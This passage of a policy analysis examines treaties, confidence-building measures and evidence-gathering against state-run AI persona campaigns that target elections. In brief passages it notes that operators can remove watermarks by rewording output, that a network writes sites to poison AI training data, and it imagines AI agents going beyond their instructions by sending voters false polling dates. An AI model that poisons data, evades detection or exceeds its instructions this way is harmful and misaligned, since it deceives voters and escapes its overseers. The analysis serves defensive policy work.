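The Global Mechanism's two thematic groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). The first group, led by Australia and Egypt, will discuss new threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure. The second, led by Malaysia and the Netherlands, will discuss the skills and institutions that countries need to protect that infrastructure.

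Elections might still come up. Nigeria counted electoral systems among the critical sectors under attack, and AI is one of the technologies that delegates most want to discuss. South Africa and Malawi also want attention given to three voluntary norms on critical infrastructure. Under the first, norm F, a state should not violate international law by intentionally damaging such infrastructure or impairing its use in providing services to the public.

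B could plausibly argue that an election is a public service and that Version 3 impairs its use by sending voters to the polls on the wrong day. But norm F covers only conduct that already violates international law, so B would first have to win its argument about intervention or sovereignty, and would then have little need for the norm. Versions 1 and 2 fit the norm even less well because they leave the voting process untouched.

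### Every state has a veto

The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so a text can pass only if no state objects. A government that runs persona campaigns can block any statement that such campaigns are illegal. So can a government that runs none but fears censorship or wants to keep the option of running them.

The rule has already slowed the work. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that a meeting before the July session ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, later named the four countries' representatives herself. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all states should have approved them. China objected to letting the chair choose the first group's topics based on which seemed to have the most support, saying this would turn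 consensus into a kind of voting.

A consensus rule also has advantages for B. It gives small states the same formal power as large ones and makes any text that passes much harder to dismiss. The 2021 passage on covert campaigns is valuable mainly because Russian, Chinese and American experts all accepted it. If only B's allies had written it, State A could call it propaganda.

A single government can also veto an outside organisation's participation, which limits who can give evidence. Britain complained that this had excluded legal scholars from the University of Exeter, who had helped to write a handbook for states preparing national positions. Estonia, backed by the EU, objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies, accusing it of supporting Russian cyber operations. A government could likewise exclude the companies and researchers that have exposed its personas.

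The thematic groups meet informally and can only send recommendations to the full membership, which next meets in 2027. An impatient majority could instead put a resolution to a vote in the General Assembly, as Russia did in 2018. The governments most often accused of covert influence, whose agreement State B most needs, would probably not support it.

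## What treaty or confidence-building measures could states agree?

Any state can block agreement in the Global Mechanism, but a smaller group can still write its own treaty, and two rivals can set up a hotline without anyone else's consent. State B would want an agreement that clearly defines what State A may not do, attracts governments other than B's allies, makes breaches detectable, leaves real people free to speak, and gives B a remedy. No option does all of this well. The table compares five possible treaties.

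| Treaty | What it bans | Who might join | Detecting a breach | Cost to free expression | If a state breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's proposed convention | Interference and hostile propaganda, undefined | Russia and a few allies | A UN body, details undecided | High | Left to negotiation |
| Ban on posing as another state's citizens | State-run fake citizens, whatever they say | Mostly states that run no such campaigns | Platform records, leaks | Low | Claim without proof of coercion |
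| Ban limited to voting | False voting instructions, and fake citizens near elections | Probably more democracies | The lie is easy to show, the sponsor is not | Very low | Claim without proof of coercion |
| General law for information operations | Many harmful operations | Depends on the text | As hard as now | Depends on the text | Could create new institutions |
| Cybercrime protocol, as China proposes | Spreading false information with AI | China and governments with similar laws | National police | High | Prosecution of individuals |

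### Russia's proposed convention

In May 2023 Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria sent the UN an outline for a treaty, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023* (2023). The Russian Federation's *Concept of UN Convention on International Information Security* lists principles that a treaty could contain, including that states abstain from "any smear campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's affairs. This principle would cover the forged bank records in Version 2 and the call to riot in Version 4, and perhaps the other two versions.

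The concept does not define propaganda or interference, and it does not mention fake identities. A truthful broadcast about corruption in A could therefore count as vilification, and A could say that its polite "retired nurse" persona does not vilify anyone.

Governments would also gain more power over speech. Each state would have a sovereign right to manage its "information and cultural space" under its own laws. The concept recognises freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it by law for reasons such as national security and morals. It omits the ICCPR's requirement that restrictions on similar grounds be necessary. It also lists the lack of mechanisms for "de-anonymization" as a threat, but a system that could unmask A's operators could also unmask dissidents. These ideas resemble Russia's policy at home. Just Security quotes Russia's 2000 doctrine on preventing "illegal informational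 and psychological influences on the mass consciousness of society".

Even making an accusation could be risky for B, because the concept rejects "unsubstantiated" accusations, especially ones that states use to justify sanctions. Accusers should have evidence, but the concept leaves the design of its verification body to later negotiation, so nobody knows who would judge whether B had enough.

A treaty would also take years to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that UN negotiations on marine biodiversity took five years. A state is already legally responsible for breaching the rules that bind it, so Russia and Iran were wrong to argue in 2023 that states would be accountable for their conduct online only once a binding treaty existed. A treaty could still make the existing rules clearer.

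### A ban on posing as another country's citizens

A narrower treaty could ignore the message and prohibit the disguise. Schroeder and colleagues recommend something similar for platforms. They would look for inauthentic, coordinated accounts because that avoids appointing a central judge of truth. A model clause for states might read:

> A state party shall not operate online accounts that deceptively pose as citizens or residents of another state party in order to influence that state's public, whatever the accounts say. This prohibition covers accounts operated by the state's own organs or by anyone acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. This article does not restrict anyone who speaks on their own behalf, under any name, and does not entitle a party to ban anonymous speech or make people prove their identity before speaking.

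The clause does not mention AI. If it did, B would have to prove that a machine wrote the messages, and A could avoid the ban by hiring people. The clause also does not restrict private speakers, unlike the 1936 broadcasting convention.

| Case | Does the clause ban it? |
|---|---|
| Version 1: opinions | Yes, because the "retired nurse" poses as a citizen of B |
| Version 2: fabricated facts | Yes, if fake citizens spread them |
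| Version 3: false voting instructions | Yes, if fake citizens send them |
| Version 4: incitement to riot | Yes, even if nobody riots |
| An exile from B who posts from A under a false name | No, she speaks on her own behalf |
| An exile whom A pays to run 50 invented citizens | Yes, if A directs the accounts |
| A private satirist who invents a foolish voter | No, no state is involved |
| A government's obvious parody account | No, it does not try to deceive |
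| A foreign police officer who poses as a buyer to catch a drug dealer | No, the officer is not trying to influence the public |
| A foreign police persona that argues against violence in an extremist forum | Probably |

The second sentence of the clause protects exiles from the treaty, but it can't stop B's government from falsely calling a real critic a foreign persona. Critics who use false names for safety would find this hard to disprove without revealing who they are. The treaty should therefore require the accusing state to prove that a foreign government ran the account, and never require critics to prove that they are real people.

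A rule against state-run personas would not affect most satire, because most satirists don't work for governments. State-run parody is harder to handle because a government could put the word "satire" in an account's profile, where few readers would see it, and run an ordinary persona campaign. A court would have to ask whether someone who saw a typical post would understand that the speaker was invented.

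A treaty ban might also cover undercover police work. An officer who talks extremists out of an attack is trying to influence people, though arguably not "the public". Drafters could allow such work when the targeted state consents. But an unpopular government could then invite an ally to use fake personas against its domestic opposition, so the exception should cover only specific criminal investigations.

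The clause also misses several methods that states already use. Russia's CopyCop network imitates news sites, which it can do without posing as citizens. The clause would cover Iran's invented American journalists when they addressed Americans, but not when they addressed Canadians. It also would not cover a real citizen of B whom A secretly pays to express A's views. A ban on all hidden state sponsorship would close these gaps, but it would also cover stations like Radio Free Europe during the years when the CIA secretly funded it, and perhaps a confidential grant to an exiled newspaper. The narrower clause seems better, even though some operators would switch to websites.

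The main difficulty is persuading states to join. Russia and Iran would have to give up a method that investigators have repeatedly traced to them, and the United States would have to give up the kind of work the Pentagon and CIA have done. Countries such as Germany, France and Moldova, which have responded openly to foreign campaigns, are more plausible founders. A treaty among them would not bind A, but it would put into legal language an objection they have so far expressed mostly as condemnation. The treaty should state that it does not imply such campaigns were previously lawful.

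If A joined and then broke the treaty, B would no longer have to prove coercion or show that anyone changed their vote. Members could also agree in advance that any of them may respond to a breach against another. That would settle the dispute over collective countermeasures, but only between members.

### A ban limited to voting

Governments that want to keep some covert tools might still accept a rule about elections. One part of it could bar states from knowingly giving another state's voters false information about whether, when, where or how they can vote. This would cover only Version 3 of the invented campaign. The word "knowingly" would protect an embassy that repeats an outdated polling date by mistake, and "whether" would cover a persona that tells eligible people they have lost the right to vote.

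This rule would barely restrict free expression, and the falsehood would be easy to prove because B's election commission publishes the correct date. The United States, Germany, New Zealand and Canada already treat at least some operations that stop people from voting as unlawful, so they would have to change little to accept the rule.

Another part could ban state-run fake citizens altogether for a fixed period, perhaps from 60 days before a national vote until officials confirm the result. The period has to include the count to cover Version 4. But A could spend the previous year making friends through its personas, stop when the ban begins and leave the old posts online. B could also call an early election with less than 60 days' notice, so the ban would sometimes have to start on the day of the announcement. A government that holds no competitive elections would gain little in return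 for its promise.

A treaty limited to elections could also lead states to argue that anything it does not cover is allowed. The drafters should state that other rules, including the ban on intervention, continue to apply all year.

### A wider law for information operations

*Why States Need an International Law for Information Operations* (Hollis, 2007) proposed a dedicated body of law long before AI personas existed. Van Benthem, Talita Dias and Hollis later returned to the idea. They think existing law already covers many information operations but is only partially effective, for four reasons.

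International law is difficult to apply to covert information operations because they are hard to find and attribute, and it is hard to connect a message to what somebody later did. The law also mostly addresses states, while private actors run most information operations. Enforcement is weak, and the law is complex, as State B has found in arguing about one campaign under the rules on intervention, sovereignty, due diligence and human rights.

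A general treaty could help with orientation by requiring governments to act against private persona firms. It could reduce complexity if it specified which rule governs which conduct, although it might simply add another set of rules. It could do much less about application, because A's operators would be just as well hidden under the treaty. Enforcement would improve only if states gave some institution the power to investigate or decide cases.

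The history of terrorism law suggests starting with a treaty on specific acts. Van Benthem and the other two lawyers recount that states never agreed on a general legal definition of terrorism, because elements such as the purpose of the act became political. States did write treaties on particular acts, such as bombings and aircraft seizures. They would probably have the same trouble defining "disinformation", but a rule against spreading false polling dates may be easier to agree on because, like the rules against bombing aircraft, it covers a specific act.

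### The cybercrime protocol

At the General Assembly's request, a UN committee is due to begin talks in Vienna on 18 January 2027 on a protocol, or additional treaty, to the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The protocol could, in theory, create new law on fake accounts. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, describes its purpose as "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate". One of those offences could be sending voters false instructions on behalf of a foreign state.

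The proposals from China and Russia are much broader. According to Anjum and Abdalla's *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), China's proposal would criminalise intentionally spreading false information using AI. It could also make companies liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using them. The false-information offence would cover Versions 2 and 3 but not the opinions in Version 1. China had already sought to criminalise spreading false information during the talks on the convention itself, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*.

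Russia's draft includes extremism, public disorder, offences about historical content, and a catch-all for other unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm. A Russian foreign ministry official, Grigory Lukyantsev, also complained in November that people can manipulate search algorithms and chatbot answers to steer public opinion, according to РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026). His concern is reasonable, since Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose hundreds of near-duplicate sites seem to be written mainly for the software that gathers text to train AI models.

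But governments could apply the same words to very different conduct. B would use "organising mass disorder" to describe sending a crowd to storm a counting centre, while another government might use it to describe an exile's announcement of a peaceful march. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* warns that countries define extremism and unlawful speech very differently. The convention already allows a good deal of cooperation against people like that exile. According to EFF, a digital rights group, it lets governments gather evidence for each other on acts that national law treats as serious, whether or not they involve cybercrime. Adding speech offences would strengthen requests for this evidence.

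A criminal treaty is also poorly suited to state campaigns because it punishes individuals. If A's intelligence officers run the personas, A's police would have to investigate their own country's intelligence service. The protocol would be more useful against a contractor in a third country, whose police could seize the firm's records. That country's electoral offences may protect only its own elections, so a narrow new offence could fill a gap. The gap matters because Britain wants proof that both the convention and other international frameworks are insufficient before states add anything. Norway asks whether technology materially changes the nature, scale or impact of a crime. An offence limited to false voting instructions has a fair chance of passing both tests.

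B might also be able to use the convention's clause on settling disputes in court, which ThreatBeat describes as a possible route for bringing Russia before the ICJ. But a case would have to concern duties under the convention, such as cooperating with investigators, and states can opt out of the clause. Russia plans to ratify with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, but their scope is not yet known.

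None of this will happen soon. By mid-November 2026, the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories, but only Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam had ratified it. Antipov (2026) explains in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* that the convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and at least 60 members before they can consider adopting a protocol. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States, which has not signed, calls talks on a protocol premature.

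The January session may not reach the offences. In January 2026 the committee failed to agree on rules of procedure for the convention's future meetings, largely because of a dispute over how far outside organisations could take part. Its chair said the committee would have to keep working on the rules, according to the United Nations transcript. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, says talks on a protocol must wait until states settle the rules.

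Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, calls the meeting another opening for Russia's "information control agenda". B should attend, if only to oppose the broad offences. But B would take a risk by proposing its own electoral offence, because China and Russia could ask for their offences in exchange. A separate treaty on voting would make such a trade harder.

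### How would anyone prove a breach?

Arms control often relies on counting or inspecting physical things, such as missiles and reactors. In a persona campaign, there is almost nothing for inspectors to count. If a state runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no AI company has a copy of the prompts, and the state can delete its logs or keep none. The same computers can also be used for legitimate work, such as translating trade documents. Finding a language model in an intelligence service's offices would therefore not establish a breach, and the service would be unlikely to let inspectors in anyway.

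Watermarks don't solve this. Some developers build a statistical pattern into a model's text so that software can recognise it later. But an operator who controls the model can switch the pattern off or have another model reword the output, and a 20-word comment is too short to test reliably. Even a perfect watermark would show only that a machine wrote the comment, not which government was responsible.

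Investigators therefore have to start with the accounts. A platform can see when somebody opened them, which devices and network addresses they share, and who paid to promote their posts. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits. They expect operators to respond by training personas to behave like a real grassroots movement.

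Mistakes would be a serious problem even with a very good detector. Suppose a platform has 10 million real users in B as well as A's 5,000 personas. Its detector catches 99% of the personas and wrongly flags one real user in a thousand. It would flag 4,950 personas and 10,000 real people, so two thirds of the flagged accounts would be genuine. A flag should start an investigation but should not be enough to delete an account or accuse a state. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly that they had flagged an account and to have a process for correcting errors.

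AI laboratories could still help, because operators often use several tools. If A's staff run the personas on a private model but translate their plans with a commercial one, the laboratory that runs the commercial model can report the plans. It can also pass login details and persona descriptions to the platforms. Hosting and payment companies may have records too, and a defector or a leaked contract could link the campaign to the government, which technical data usually cannot do.

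A treaty could require its members to preserve such records and answer questions about them. A's refusal would not prove its guilt, but the treaty could then let B rely on circumstantial evidence, as the ICJ let Britain do in *Corfu Channel*.

### An observatory to assess the evidence

Governments distrust each other's evidence, so a third party needs to assess it. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, NGOs and international institutions. It would standardise evidence, give approved researchers secure access to data, and combine technical signals with journalism and whistleblower reports. An impartial international body would examine claims about severe cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties or sanctions.

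The observatory would not ban anything, so it could begin outside the UN and without A's consent. It would pose little threat to free expression if it investigated accounts and sponsors rather than opinions and protected the data it received. It would depend on platforms for much of that data. It would also need money from several sources, because A would dismiss a body that only B's allies paid for.

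An observatory would have to look beyond the large platforms and beyond English. In their study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite estimates that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and that radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 countries surveyed. Posts can reach people who are offline through talk shows and conversation, where any sign that an account was fake may disappear. The observatory would need local-language researchers to detect this spread.

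### Contact points and the US-China channel

Some of the easiest steps only help governments contact each other. The UN has a directory of contact points, which began as a Russian proposal, according to the news site Red Hot Cyber. NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, reports that Russia now wants to improve it. States designed the directory for incidents such as a hacked power grid, but B could use it to notify a country that hosts a persona firm, and that notice would also support a due diligence claim.

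The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, has 16 voluntary measures on cybersecurity, including contact points and consultations to reduce misunderstandings. The OSCE also sends observers to elections, and governments could ask them to report on suspicious networks as well as polling stations. But its members decide by consensus, and neither China nor Iran belongs to it.

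The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The quoted statements don't define an incident. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026).

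The channel could be useful if AI agents go beyond their instructions. Suppose American officials find agents on Chinese servers sending false polling dates to voters in Ohio two days before an election. They could ask Beijing to stop the agents without first proving who was in charge. If Chinese officials had not known about the agents, they could switch them off without admitting anything. If they had known, they would at least learn that the Americans had noticed. Officials would soon stop taking the channel seriously if either government used it to complain about every suspicious account, so it would work best for urgent cases like Versions 3 and 4.

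### Exercises, pledges and shared statements

Governments should practise using these contacts before an election. In a joint exercise, B's officials could discover false voting instructions three days before a mock vote, with the contractor in one country and the server in another. Participants would learn whether the contacts respond, which ministry may order the server offline, and what evidence it needs. Russia has proposed UN cyber exercises for developing countries, and the 33 states that want the Global Mechanism to discuss realistic scenarios could include this one.

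Two governments could also promise not to aim personas at each other's voters. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a similar pledge in 2015, when they promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. Researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun before the pledge. American officials later accused China of breaking it. In September 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States guarantee not to interfere in each other's affairs, including elections. The US Justice Department dismissed the offer as propaganda.

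Putin's offer also shows why the wording matters. Russia counts American support for opposition groups as interference, so each side could have accused the other of a breach immediately. A promise not to operate fake citizens would be clearer and would not restrict open speech. If A broke it, B would have no new legal claim unless both governments had intended it to be binding. But B could publish the evidence and withdraw its own promise, and other governments would know exactly what A had agreed to.

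A shared interpretive statement would do more to clarify the law. Governments would jointly declare how they read a rule that already binds them, as the African Union and EU have done on sovereignty. Legal scholars have written similar texts, including the Oxford Statement on information operations. Opinio Juris' *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law* (2021), which discusses that statement, points out that most harm from disinformation is indirect and occurs when people choose to act on it, which makes responsibility hard to establish. Governments could address this for elections by declaring that a state coerces another if it knowingly deceives a significant number of the other's voters into losing their vote.

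Such a statement needs no ratification or inspectors, and it would count as evidence of *opinio juris* for every government that signed. Germany and New Zealand could accept it without changing their positions much, and even the United States might. It would not cover Version 1 or deter A by itself, and A could still deny running the accounts.
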